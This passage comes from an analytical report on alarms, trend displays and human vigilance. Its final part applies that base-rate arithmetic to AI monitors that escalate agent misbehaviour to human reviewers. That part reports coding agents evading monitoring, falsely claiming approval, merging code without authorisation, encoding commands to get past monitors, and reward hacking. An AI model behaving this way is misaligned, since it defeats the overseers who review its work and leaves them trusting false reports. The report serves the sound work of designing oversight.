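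FAA rules called for a safety alert, a warning that gives the other aircraft's position and, if feasible, an action to take immediately. The controller did not issue one to either crew. The NTSB concluded that a standard safety alert could have allowed either crew to avert the collision.

The controller contacted the helicopter within seconds of the alert, so it would be wrong to present this as a case of alarm fatigue. The alert may not even have prompted the call, because the controller later recalled noticing the conflict during a routine scan. The NTSB's analysis gives other reasons why the response was inadequate. One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, with 12 aircraft on frequency 90 seconds before the collision and 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes. Asking a question took less thought than composing a safety alert. The crew had also said that they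 could see the jet, and visual separation had worked many times before.

The controller also had very little time. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite research in which a controller and pilot took an average of 10.8 seconds to exchange an instruction, and an airplane about to land took 10 to 12 seconds to level off and begin climbing. Together these would take up 21 to 23 of the 26 seconds, leaving the controller three to five seconds to notice the alert, understand it and choose an instruction. The controller might have had longer if a helicopter could turn away faster than an airplane can climb.

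The NTSB did criticise the alert. In a companion presentation with the same title as Soper's, Wilson (2026) reports that the alert looks and sounds the same however serious the conflict is. Conflict alerts were common at the airport, and Wilson lists desensitisation as "a concern", not as a cause. Wilson also says that clearer signs of severity would reduce the mental work and speed up the response, and the staff proposed two recommendations to the FAA on the alert system. This is an argument for graded alerts, since the controller's alert gave no sign that this conflict was worse than the many others.

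In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first cites the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach. It also blames the FAA for failing to review such routes regularly and to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision.

### Can supervisors safely discount false alarms?

The laboratory and field results are consistent if false alarms do little harm to supervisors who have other information about the situation. Manzey's participants ignored many alarms when they had no other information, but hardly any when they could check whether the alarm was correct. Air traffic controllers have radar, radio and their own plan for the traffic, and they often act before the alert. They can leave a false alert unanswered because they already know the aircraft will pass safely.

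This explanation is probably right for ordinary work, but Manzey's participants checked nearly all the false alarms instead of discounting them, and got less of their other work done. A controller who can check an alert by glancing at the radar gives up much less other work. When Manzey and colleagues gave people more to do, some went back to ignoring the least reliable alarms, although they could still check them.

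An alarm matters most when the supervisor has overlooked something, perhaps because they were busy or the danger was hard to see. Either would also make them less likely to check the alarm correctly. Wickens and colleagues found a sign of this in their field data. When the paths of two aircraft were harder to visualise, controllers relied more on the alert system but complied with it less. A controller's skill at dismissing alerts about easy conflicts is therefore weak evidence of their skill with difficult ones.

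A check can also give the wrong result, which never happened in Manzey's experiments. In Washington, the controller in effect checked the alert by questioning the helicopter crew, who replied that they had the traffic in sight. Wilson says the controller's expectation that they would see that particular jet was not valid. In a plant, a trend display that uses the same faulty gauge as the alarm will show the same error, so the supervisor needs a second gauge or a colleague at the tank to discover it.

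Supervisors can probably discount false alarms safely when they have time for a quick check of each alarm against accurate, separate information. Nobody has tested this directly with experienced supervisors and rare true alarms.

A convincing test would put working controllers in a realistic simulator for several weeks. Half would get alerts that are true 60% of the time, and the other half alerts that are true 10% of the time. The system would catch the same share of real conflicts for both groups, so that only the false alarms differed. Each group would work in light and heavy traffic, sometimes with a full radar picture and sometimes with one that updates late. Eye tracking and radio recordings would help the researchers identify true alerts about conflicts the controller had not yet noticed. For those alerts, they would time how long the controller took to give an instruction that separated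 the aircraft. A question like the one in Washington would not count as a response.

If false alarms don't harm people who have a good independent view, the two groups should respond equally well with the full display, even in heavy traffic. The group with more false alarms should respond worse only when the display is late. If that group responded worse with the full display in light traffic, the explanation would be wrong. A difference that appeared only in heavy traffic would suggest that spare time matters more than the display.

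If false alarms reduced the share of true alerts that controllers answer in time from 95% to 85%, the test would need about 1,100 sessions to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That provides about 140 true, unnoticed alerts for each of the eight combinations of alert, traffic and picture, with only one such alert per session to keep them rare.

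## Do trend displays bring earlier detection, and can people keep watching them?

A trend display doesn't interrupt supervisors, so it can't annoy them with false alarms, but it helps only when someone looks at it. In several simulator studies, people with better trend and overview displays noticed more problems, or noticed them sooner. However, those tests lasted minutes or a few hours, and people get worse at noticing some kinds of problems the longer they keep watch.

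### The NOVA Chemicals comparison

*Supporting Key Console Operator Interactions through the Control System Interface* (Errington, DeMaere and Wade, 2005) describes a 2004 study of two groups of operators at NOVA Chemicals' ethylene site in Joffre, Alberta, Canada. The study used the company's training simulators. One group normally worked with traditional screens, each showing a single diagram with readings as numbers. The other group came from a newer plant whose screens followed a design by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, the industry group that also ran the alarm display trial at Sasol.

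In the new design, four upper screens always showed an overview of the operator's whole area, including graphs of key values. When an operator selected a reading, a graph of its history appeared beside the controls. Operators with the traditional screens had to call up a graph separately.

Ten operators used the traditional screens and 11 used the new ones, according to Chemical Processing's *ASM Outperforms Traditional Interface* (2006). Plant experts based the simulated upsets on past incidents at the site and matched them between the two plants. "Early detection" meant noticing the upset before the first alarm.

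| | Traditional screens | New screens |
|---|---|---|
| Upsets detected before the first alarm | 10% | 47.7% |
| Scenarios completed successfully | 70% | 95.5% |
| Mean time to complete | 18.1 minutes | 10.6 minutes |

Each operator faced nine scenarios, but Errington and colleagues give times for only four. The percentages also fit four scenarios per operator, which would mean early detection in 4 of 40 attempts on the traditional screens and 21 of 44 on the new ones. If the other five scenarios showed a smaller difference, leaving them out would exaggerate the benefit.

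The researchers used an 80% confidence level, which would accept a chance difference one time in five. The difference in completion time passes a much stricter test. A gap that large would arise by chance about 0.3% of the time, based on the statistic they report.

The bigger problem is that the two groups differed in more than their screens. The operators were not randomly assigned, and each group worked with a simulator of its own plant. Errington and colleagues tested the operators' plant knowledge and recorded their experience, and Errington's Chemical Processing article describes the groups as equally skilled. But equally skilled operators may still find an upset easier to handle in a plant that opened in 2000 than in one from around 1980, even if the same valve fails in both.

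Besides the graphs and the permanent overview, the new screens also showed several levels of detail side by side, used less colour for normal conditions, put alarm information on the navigation tabs and gave quick access to procedures. Any of these could have produced part of the improvement, so the study can't show how much came from the trends.

NOVA and the consortium paid for the study and had both helped develop the new design. The study team also used the results to estimate that the screens could save the plant about $800,000 a year. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but an independent replication would be more useful than another study by the same sponsors.

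Even if the new screens caused all of the improvement, operators using them did not detect 52% of the upsets before the first alarm. These operators also knew they were being tested and had good reason to expect problems.

### Which part of the display helps?

Tharanathan, Bullemer and colleagues (2010), in *Functional Versus Schematic Overview Displays*, had the same people use two displays, which avoided the problem of comparing two plants. Eighteen professional operators from two refineries watched recorded upsets in a simulated refinery unit. One display showed readings as numbers on a diagram of the equipment. The other arranged the same readings by function and drew them as small shapes that showed how close each value was to its normal and alarm limits. One of the eight kinds of shape was a trend.

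The operators' main task was to match pictures of flags, which stood in for the other work of a shift. Meanwhile, they called out changes in the plant, such as a reading leaving its normal range. The researchers also paused each recording twice and asked them whether particular values were normal, abnormal or in alarm.

Operators detected 28.8% of the changes with the functional display and 11.9% with the diagram. They answered 62.8% of the questions correctly with the functional display and 56.4% with the diagram. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. They matched as many flags with either display, so detecting more changes did not reduce how much of their main work they did.

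Operators still missed 71% of the changes with the better display. Its advantage was also smaller in complicated upsets, and Tharanathan and colleagues suggest that many shapes changing at once may overwhelm people. The displays differed in both shapes and layout, so the experiment can't separate their effects, although the operators gave more credit to the shapes. Most of those shapes compare a present value with its limits, so the result supports showing readings in context more than showing their history. The consortium funded this study as well.

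A nuclear experiment came closer to testing trend graphs, because one of its displays added them to an ordinary plant diagram. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, recruited six licensed crews from a working boiling water reactor plant and used a full simulator of that type of plant. They compared three displays for the turbine side:

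- a computer version of the plant's old wall panels
- the same diagrams with miniature trends and some other graphics
- an ecological display, the kind that Burns recommends, built around the plant's functions and physical relationships

The alarm displays were the same in all three conditions. The first alarm came five to ten minutes into each scenario, which usually continued for another 30 to 40 minutes. An expert scored the operators' actions against a solution experts had worked out beforehand. The plant's procedures covered the fault in half the scenarios, and in the rest the operators had to reason it out without a procedure.

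The ecological display had a marked advantage only before the first alarm, and only when the procedures did not cover the fault. Lau and colleagues describe the other differences as negligible. Adding miniature trends to the diagrams did not give operators the same benefit, perhaps because a designer can't know which graph to add for an unforeseen fault.

Each crew faced only one unforeseen fault with each display, so this finding is based on six scores per display. Six scores are too few to rule out a modest benefit from the miniature trends.

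Other experiments have changed only the information about time. In a simulated power plant, people had to detect and handle faults that were either local or affected the whole system. They responded significantly faster when the display included past trends, whether or not it also showed a prediction. This supports trend displays more directly than the NOVA result does, but people may have responded faster either because they noticed the fault sooner or because they decided more quickly what to do.

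The rate-of-change line that Yin and colleagues added to trend displays in 2011 also helped, though the participants were students. *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface* (Yin, Wickens and colleagues, 2015) studied predictions on a plant diagram, and later researchers cite it as evidence that predictive displays help people control industrial processes.

In a separate experiment, people detected problems earlier with Trendicons, Smallman and Cook's small trend symbols, than with trend graphs or plain numbers. They could also oversee about five times as many values. Their first guesses about which display would work best were wrong, which fits the theory that people are poor judges of displays.

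### Noticing a fault and finding its cause

A display can help supervisors detect a fault without helping them diagnose it. In the reactor, a fouled cooler would make the valve open while the temperature stayed flat, but so would warmer cooling water, lower water pressure or a reaction giving off more heat. To tell these causes apart, the supervisor needs other readings, such as the temperature of the water entering the cooler.

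The distillation column that Adhitya and colleagues simulated had the same problem. Losing its hot oil supply set off the same alarms in the same order as when deposits fouled the reboiler, the heat exchanger that boils liquid at the bottom of the column. The oil flow reading distinguished the two faults because it fell to zero only when the supply failed. An early warning of the next alarm didn't help students tell the faults apart, which may be partly why they answered sooner with the warnings but no more accurately.

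The researchers accepted either answer for another pair of faults, loss of the column's cooling water and a fouled condenser, because no available reading distinguished them. A better display could not have distinguished them without another sensor.

The theory behind ecological displays predicted that they would help operators solve unfamiliar problems, but in Lau's study their advantage disappeared once the first alarm had sounded. The NOVA operators completed more scenarios with the new screens, which is better evidence that the displays help with the whole task. But those screens made procedures as well as trends easier to access, so the improvement may not reflect better diagnosis.

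People use trend displays to work out what to do. *ACT-R based human digital twin to enhance operators’ performance in process industries* describes an experiment in which 11 participants acted as control room operators. After a disturbance, they typically consulted the trend panel and then made a correction. A trend display used this way can be valuable even if nobody was watching it when the fault began.

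### Bainbridge's argument for alarms

The best-known case against relying on people to watch is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. She notes that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the result. But she argues that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, citing vigilance research going back to Norman Mackworth's work of 1950. She concludes that an automatic alarm system with sound must do the basic monitoring for unlikely faults.

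Making operators keep a log is a traditional way to try to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Staging extra faults for the same purpose will make operators stop trusting the computer if the faults look like computer failures.

Bainbridge also doubts that better displays would solve the problem. A designer could draw the correct range for each value on the screen, but an operator won't watch that screen if the automatic control hardly ever fails. And a computer that can calculate the range can also compare the reading with it and sound an alarm.

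This argument is strong for faults that a designer can define in advance, but weaker for an odd combination of readings that nobody thought to write a rule for, which an experienced operator might recognise on a graph. Bainbridge makes a related point, that the automatic system itself should detect unusual changes as well as breached limits. Automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it, as the reactor's controller did, so that the trend becomes visible too late.

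Bainbridge's argument creates a difficulty for alarms too. If people can't be relied on to watch the plant, they may also fail to notice when the alarm system stops working. An operator who has seen it work for months has little reason to keep checking it. Bainbridge suggests that operators who must notice a rare event quickly may need "alarms on alarms".

An alarm system could send a signal to a separate device every few seconds, and the device could sound a horn if the signal stopped. This would catch an alarm system that had lost power, but not one with the wrong limit or one connected to a stuck gauge. If a tank's gauge sticks at 60%, an alarm set at 80% stays silent however high the level rises. A trend display could reveal this fault, because the line would be perfectly flat when the level normally wobbles a little, but only if somebody looked at it and knew what the line should look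 like.

### What happens over two hours

The vigilance decrement builds up over a long watch. It differs from the tendency to miss targets because they are rare, which matters for people who review cases one at a time. Two FAA experiments from the late 1980s show that the decrement depends on what people are watching for.

Thackray and Touchstone (1988), in *An Evaluation of the Effects of High Visual Taskload*, had 48 students watch 16 aircraft on a simulated radar screen for two hours. Some events were obvious: three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude. Others were harder to see, since students had to compare numbers to notice that two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. An event occurred about every three minutes and lasted up to 90 seconds.

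The students never missed the Xs, and the time they took to notice them stayed at about nine seconds. For aircraft at the same altitude, their average detection time rose from 19.8 seconds in the first half hour to 28.8 seconds in the last. They missed 4% of these events in the first hour and 13% in the second.

Thackray and Touchstone filmed the students' faces and could analyse 40 of the 98 missed events in full. In 39 of them, the student's eyes were open and scanning the screen. A supervisor who appears to be watching may therefore not be taking in what is on the screen, and a camera that checks for closed eyes would not detect the problem.

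These results make Bainbridge's half-hour limit look too strict. After an hour, the students still caught 87% of the difficult events and all of the obvious ones. But events came far more often than serious faults do in a well-run plant, and two hours is much shorter than a shift.

The second experiment, reported in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989), tested whether an alert helps and what happens when it fails. Twenty students had an alert that signaled when two aircraft were at the same altitude, and another 20 had no alert. Without it, the average detection time rose from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 seconds in the second. Students with the alert located the two aircraft and responded in about 6.6 seconds, and they did not slow down over the session.

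The researchers programmed the alert to miss two of the 24 events in each session, one early and one near the end. Students with the alert found 35 of the 40 events it missed, and students without it found 36 of the same 40. The researchers had expected students with the alert to rely on it and overlook these events. Students with the alert took 28 seconds to find the early one, compared with 14 for students without it, but the difference near the end was small and could have been due to chance.

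This is encouraging for alarms, because the alert helped without making people much worse at catching its failures. But it only partly answers Bainbridge, because the researchers had told the students that the alert would miss a few events and that catching them was an important part of the job. An operator whose alarm has worked for a year gets no such reminder, and Thackray and Touchstone call for long field studies of systems that rarely fail.

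### The studies behind the Washington findings

US investigators used the 1989 experiment in their analysis of the Washington collision. The tower's operations supervisor had been in that position for more than two hours and did not recall the conflict alert. Homendy reports that the NTSB concluded the long watch and complacency had probably reduced the supervisor's alertness, and that it recommended the FAA limit the time supervisors spend on position. The recommendation is sensible, but the experiment tested students rather than controllers and can't show how alert one supervisor was that night.

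The NTSB also cited a study in which experienced controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds. In *Applying Eye-Tracking Technology to Explore the Visual Scanning Practices* (2021), Crutchfield, Kang and colleagues recorded the eye movements of retired tower controllers who worked as FAA instructors. The controllers ran simulated airport traffic while six unexpected events occurred, including a smoking engine, a flock of birds and an aircraft trying to land on the wrong runway. Using data from 12 controllers, the researchers measured the time from the start of each event to the start of the look that led the controller to report it.

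The range was wide because some events were much harder to spot than others. Controllers who detected events quickly did not look around measurably more than slower ones, or in a different pattern. Crutchfield and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a real difference because they studied so few people, all of them experts.

The scenarios were busy and lasted 22 to 38 minutes, so these delays provide little evidence about the vigilance decrement. They do show that experts who are fresh and working hard can take more than three minutes to notice something in plain view. Even a well-designed trend display faces the same competition for attention.

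### Does a trend have to be watched?

The radar experiments set a harder task than most trend displays would, because each event disappeared after 90 seconds. A graph keeps earlier readings on the screen, so a supervisor who misses a slow drift at ten o'clock can still see it at eleven.

Suppose the reactor's operator glances at a graph of the valve once an hour, and has only a 30% chance of noticing the drift each time. The chance of noticing it at least once in six hours is:

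1 − 0.7⁶ = 0.88, or 88%

By then the valve is 70% open, with six hours left before cooling runs short. But someone who glances at the display once an hour has a 2.5% chance of looking during a fault that lasts 90 seconds.

The calculation overstates the benefit of the trend display because it treats each glance as an independent chance to notice the drift. An operator who doesn't realise that the valve matters will probably overlook it all six times. The drift may also be hard to see, and Homendy notes that gradual change can delay people's recognition of a conflict. A display that marks the drift clearly might make it more like the three Xs, which students noticed as quickly after two hours as at the start. None of the experiments tested this with a trend display.

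People may not look at trend displays even once an hour. Most commercial patient monitors can show trends, but critical-care staff seldom use them, according to research reviewed in *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine*. A plant could add a check of a few graphs to the hourly routine, although Bainbridge's warning about logs applies here too. Asking the operator to say where each value is heading would probably help, because that is harder to do without paying attention than copying down a number.

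### What a fair test would need

The NOVA study compared two whole designs, and the radar experiments had no trend display, so neither isolated the effect of trend displays. A fair test would give one group alarms, a second group trend displays and a third group both, all covering the same values. If the graphs included the reactor's valve position, the alarm group would need an alarm on the valve's position or its rate of change. Otherwise the trend group might detect problems earlier only because it had a more informative reading.

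Researchers would randomly assign professional operators to the groups and train them equally on a simulator of a plant where none of them had worked. Each session would last a full shift and include ordinary control-room work. Half the shifts would have no fault, and the rest would have only one, at an unpredictable time. Some faults would develop over hours and others within seconds. In a few additional shifts, the alarm system would fail silently, to test which operators notice.

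The researchers would record when the operator first noticed each fault, whether they found the right cause, and whether the correction came in time. They would also count needless interventions on the quiet shifts, since a harmless fluctuation can prompt a person watching a graph to intervene, just as it can trigger an alarm.

Such a test would occupy one simulator day and night for nearly eight months. If one display led operators to detect 75% of faults in time and another 50%, researchers would need about 58 faults of each kind with each display to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With three displays and two kinds of fault, they would need 348 eight-hour shifts with a fault and as many without. The time required may explain why researchers have settled for short sessions with frequent faults.

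If trend displays work as their advocates hope, the trend group should detect slow faults earlier than the alarm group, even in the last hours of a shift. If that lead disappears by then, a plant would do better to use an alarm on the drift to alert the operator and show the graph alongside it. The alarm group should detect sudden faults sooner at any hour.

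## What changes when an AI monitor escalates rare events

An AI monitor takes over the job of watching a screen and waiting for something to happen, which Bainbridge thought people could not do. It can read every session, at any hour, and the reviewer sees only the cases it escalates. But if real harm is very rare, nearly all of those cases can be harmless even when the monitor is good.

### Ten harmful sessions in a million

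Suppose a company runs a million AI sessions, ten of them harmful, and a reviewer needs five minutes for each escalated case. The company can set its monitor to be loose or strict.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions caught | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Share of harmless sessions flagged | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 10 |
| Cases sent to reviewers | 1,009 | 16 |
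| Share of those cases that are harmful | 0.9% | 38% |
| Review time | 84 hours | 80 minutes |

At either setting, this monitor is much more sensitive than the pump monitor from the earlier example, with a d′ of about 4.4 or 4.5 compared with 3.3. Yet at the loose setting, under 1% of the cases it escalates are harmful sessions, whereas 28% of the pump alarms were real faults, because harmful sessions are 2,000 times rarer than pump faults.

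The loose setting catches three more harmful sessions and takes about 83 more hours of review, or 28 hours for each extra catch. That time is well spent if a harmful session could expose a million customers' records. But the 28-hour figure holds only if the reviewer recognises every harmful session, including one that comes after several hundred harmless ones. The loose setting produces 111 false alarms for each true one, which risks causing alarm fatigue. In Manzey's cry-wolf experiments, even the least reliable alarms were true 10% of the time, about eleven times as often as alarms at the loose setting.

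At the strict setting, the workload is unlikely to tire the reviewers, but they get little practice. If four people share the 16 cases, each sees one or two harmful sessions, too few to learn what different kinds of harm look like. No reviewer sees the other four harmful sessions.

The workload also depends on how long a million sessions take. If they take a day, the loose setting produces 42 cases an hour, enough to keep three or four people busy around the clock. If they take a month, it produces about 34 cases a day, less than three hours' work for one person.

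A second automated stage can reduce the reviewer's workload. Suppose an AI investigator examines the 1,009 cases, keeps 90% of the harmful ones and discards 95% of the rest. About 58 cases remain, eight of them harmful, and the reviewer needs five hours instead of 84. This works only if the investigator's mistakes differ from the monitor's. Two stages built on the same model may well misjudge the same harmless sessions, in which case the investigator will pass on most of the false alarms.

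### How rare is misbehaviour?

The figure of ten in a million is an assumption, and it is much too low for milder misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. About 2% contained severe evasion of monitoring, and about 2% contained severe misrepresentation of success. For instance, agents merged code into the main version without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it.

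A rate of 2% means 20,000 cases per million sessions. If the loose setting caught 90% of them, it would send reviewers 18,000 true cases and 980 false ones. The positive predictive value would be 95%, but the review would take almost 1,600 hours. A better monitor would not help, because almost all the alarms would be true. The company has to decide which true cases need a person at all, much as a plant's engineers do when they review their alarms.

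Published tests of AI monitors usually contain plenty of misbehaviour, so their alarms are more likely to be true than they would be in ordinary use. OpenTools' news article *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI models read logs of agents' work. The models caught about 98% of reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in how its task is scored instead of doing the task. They also raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so 40% of their alarms were true. If reward hacking were a hundred times rarer, the same models would make 20 real catches and still raise at least 3,000 false alarms, so under 1% of their alarms would be true.

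### OpenAI's monitor of its own agents

*How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes a monitor that checks the coding agents used by OpenAI's staff. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, was one of the company's most capable models at the time. It read each session in full, including the agent's reasoning and commands, and covered all but about 0.1% of internal coding traffic. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

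Out of tens of millions of sessions, the monitor gave about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the top level. That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 sessions, which is between the rates for the loose and strict settings in the example. Many of the moderate alerts came from staff who were deliberately testing the agents. At five minutes each, 1,000 alerts would take about 83 hours to review, but that time covers at least ten times as many sessions as the example has. A company of OpenAI's size can manage a load like this.

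The absence of top-level alerts is harder to interpret. If the monitor detects every such case, finding none in ten million sessions means the true rate is below about three in ten million, with 95% confidence. If it detects half of them, the limit is about six in ten million. If it can't detect a kind of behaviour, the absence of alerts sets no limit on how often that behaviour occurs. This matters more than it would in a plant, because agents can hide what they do in ways that plant equipment doesn't. OpenAI found agents encoding their commands in a way that got around monitors.

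The company also said that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported themselves. This is reassuring, but it is a weak test, because employees mostly report what is easy to notice.

OpenAI's account of 29 October 2026 lists better checks. The company tests its monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. Recorded incidents and simulated attacks show only whether the monitor catches kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has already thought of. An audit could reveal new kinds, but a random audit is unlikely to find rare events unless it is very large. At the strict setting in the example, four harmful sessions are hidden among nearly a million unflagged ones. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, auditors would have to read about 527,000 sessions, which would take people 44,000 hours. The audit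 therefore has to be automated or concentrate on sessions that look suspicious for some other reason.

A company must also decide what happens while staff check whether an alert is true. In a multistage system that SecurityWeek described in August 2026, high-priority alerts page security and research staff at once. If staff cannot conclusively prove within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they must pause the activity.

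Under the 30-minute rule, the AI system pauses if nobody resolves an alert in time, whereas aircraft keep flying when an air traffic controller is too busy to deal with one. Too many alerts therefore cause delays rather than missed harm. A responder who needs five minutes per alert can resolve six in 30 minutes, so if seven arrive at once, the system pauses. Each pause holds up a colleague's work, which gives tired staff a reason to declare alerts false too readily, so the rule's protection depends on how strictly they interpret "conclusively".

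### What security teams do with alerts

Companies have dealt with this kind of escalation for years in security operations centres. Software raises alerts about possible attacks on computer networks, junior analysts sort them, and more experienced colleagues investigate the ones that look serious. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies of AI tools for this work.

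They trace the difficulty to the same arithmetic, which Axelsson's classic analysis applied to intrusion detection. At one large centre, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. An analyst who spent five minutes on every alert would work 833 hours for each true attack. In the example's loose setting, 0.9% of alerts are true cases, a share about 90 times as high.

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 report from the security company Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them, and said that 83% were false. The remaining 17% is 1,700 times the share linked to attacks at the centre above, which makes the job look easier. But the two figures probably measure different things. An alert about an employee who broke a security rule is correct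 but isn't an attack, so it would count as true in one tally and not in the other, as a nuisance alarm does in a plant. Vectra AI sells products that reduce alerts, so it has an interest in the problem looking large.

Nobody reads every alert at these rates. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts write blanket rules that suppress whole types of alert, skim the list by severity, and rely heavily on the severity score that the software assigns. Conklin and colleagues call it rational to ignore a type of alert that harmless local activity explains. That holds until an attacker sets off the same type of alert, and the analyst's rule then hides an attack that the software detected. Reviewers of AI agents could easily fall into the same habit. If an agent trips the monitor every night by running a legitimate backup, a reviewer will soon close "copied files to an outside server" alerts without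 reading them.

The survey covers 87 systems but offers limited evidence on remedies, because researchers tested only a few of them in working centres and most of the others on public datasets or in simulations. Evidence that sustained false alarms worsen analysts' decisions comes largely from interviews in which analysts described their own impressions. Research on security centres therefore shows convincingly that overload happens and how analysts cope with it, but not how many attacks they miss as a result.

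### A simulated reviewer who tires

Escalating more cases could let more harm through if reviewers get worse as cases pile up. To explore this, Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a coding agent that asks before it acts. A guard program gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and a reviewer decides on those above it.

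The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until the number of reviews exceeds a set capacity. After that, the chance of recognising a dangerous action drops by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × reviews beyond capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 is 100% reliable for the first 25 actions, 60% reliable at the 45th, and 20% reliable from the 65th on. Dangerous actions can get through if the guard lets them pass or the tired reviewer approves them. Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

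| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through when everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was worse than escalating at a middle rate at all three capacities. The reason to hold some cases back is entirely that reviewers tire. When Turan left fatigue out and counted a missed catastrophe as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy was to escalate almost everything.

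Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and says so. For simplicity, the simulation assumes a reviewer who starts out perfect, loses two points with each review and never takes a break. A real reviewer might decline more slowly, or recover during breaks.

The result also depends on the guard being able to tell dangerous actions from safe ones to some extent. Escalating fewer actions helps only when the ones the guard lets pass are mostly harmless. If the guard chose at random, escalating everything would catch more dangerous actions than escalating only some, because even the exhausted reviewer recognises one dangerous action in five, while nobody catches those the guard lets pass.

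The simulation used 125 actions, chosen to be hard, and Turan had labelled 83 of them as dangerous. Two-thirds is far higher than ten in a million, but Turan's curve can still be applied to the earlier example. Suppose each reviewer has a capacity of 25. At the strict setting, one reviewer would handle all 16 cases while fresh and catch all six harmful ones. At the loose setting, one reviewer working through all 1,009 cases would catch about two of the nine harmful ones. Eleven reviewers, enough to complete the 84 hours of review in a single shift, would catch about five. Catching all nine would take 41 reviewers with about 25 cases each. If fatigue were close to this severe, the loose setting would be worth using only with far more staff than the review time suggests.

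### Disagreement about what is dangerous

Turan also tested whether reviewers would agree on which actions are risky, again without human participants. Three AI personas rated the actions, one told to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. Human reviewers may agree more or less than these personas did.

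Some disagreement between reviewers seems inevitable, however, and it makes the monitor's positive predictive value harder to measure. A tank overflow is a matter of fact, but whether an agent should have installed a software package without asking depends on how much risk the reviewer will tolerate. If the pragmatic reviewer works the morning shift and the cautious one works the afternoon, the positive predictive value will appear to rise when the shift changes.

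### Adjusting escalation to the reviewer

In Turan's simulation, the best escalation rate depends on how much more the reviewer can handle. Conklin and colleagues propose estimating this continuously on a submarine, where the technician who watches for attacks on the boat's network of nearly a thousand devices also helps track other vessels and plan the use of weapons. The boat's systems already record things that keep the technician busy, such as more than 15 vessels nearby, or three or more manoeuvres in the past hour. When these indicate a heavy load, the software handles more of the minor alerts itself.

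Quieting alerts at the busiest moments is dangerous because an attack might do the most damage then. The proposed software therefore keeps a separate estimate of how exposed the boat is to attack, and lowers the alert threshold whenever the boat's communications are open. It also saves every case it handles alone for a later audit. Conklin and colleagues have not tested the design with operators, and they describe the link between these signs and the quality of review as a hypothesis.

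### Missing what one seldom sees

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Unlike the vigilance decrement, this effect doesn't require a long watch, so a reviewer who sees 111 harmless cases for each harmful one may miss harmful ones even before getting tired.

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People learn to answer "no" quickly when it is nearly always the correct answer.

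Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were slips, in which people saw the tool just after pressing the wrong key. When they let volunteers correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. But when Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) allowed corrections in a harder search of luggage images, people still missed targets much more often when they were rare. Slips seem to explain the effect in easy searches but not in harder ones, which are the kind that matter here.

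Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found that rarity mainly makes people demand more evidence before they say "yes". If a company chooses the loose setting to avoid misses, its reviewers may therefore quietly counteract that choice by applying a stricter threshold of their own.

Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a special session, where half had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. The special session also differed in that no patient's treatment depended on the answers, which may have made the radiologists readier to report a cancer. Even so, such a large gap is hard to explain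 without the effect of rarity.

All of these people were searching pictures, while someone who reviews an AI agent reads text, usually with the monitor's reason for flagging it. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested a task more like that review. Participants handled 300 emails in a simulated office job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails were attacks. An attack was significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate.

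If the miss rates from the 2005 experiment applied to AI sessions, they would remove most of the loose setting's advantage. At that setting, reviewers would miss 30% of the nine harmful sessions and recognise about 6.3. At the strict setting, where 38% of cases are harmful, they would miss perhaps 7% of the six and recognise 5.6. The company would be paying for 83 extra hours of review to catch less than one extra session. The monitor's explanation may well help reviewers do better, but the loose setting's advantage still depends heavily on their miss rate, which companies rarely know.

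### Inserting test cases

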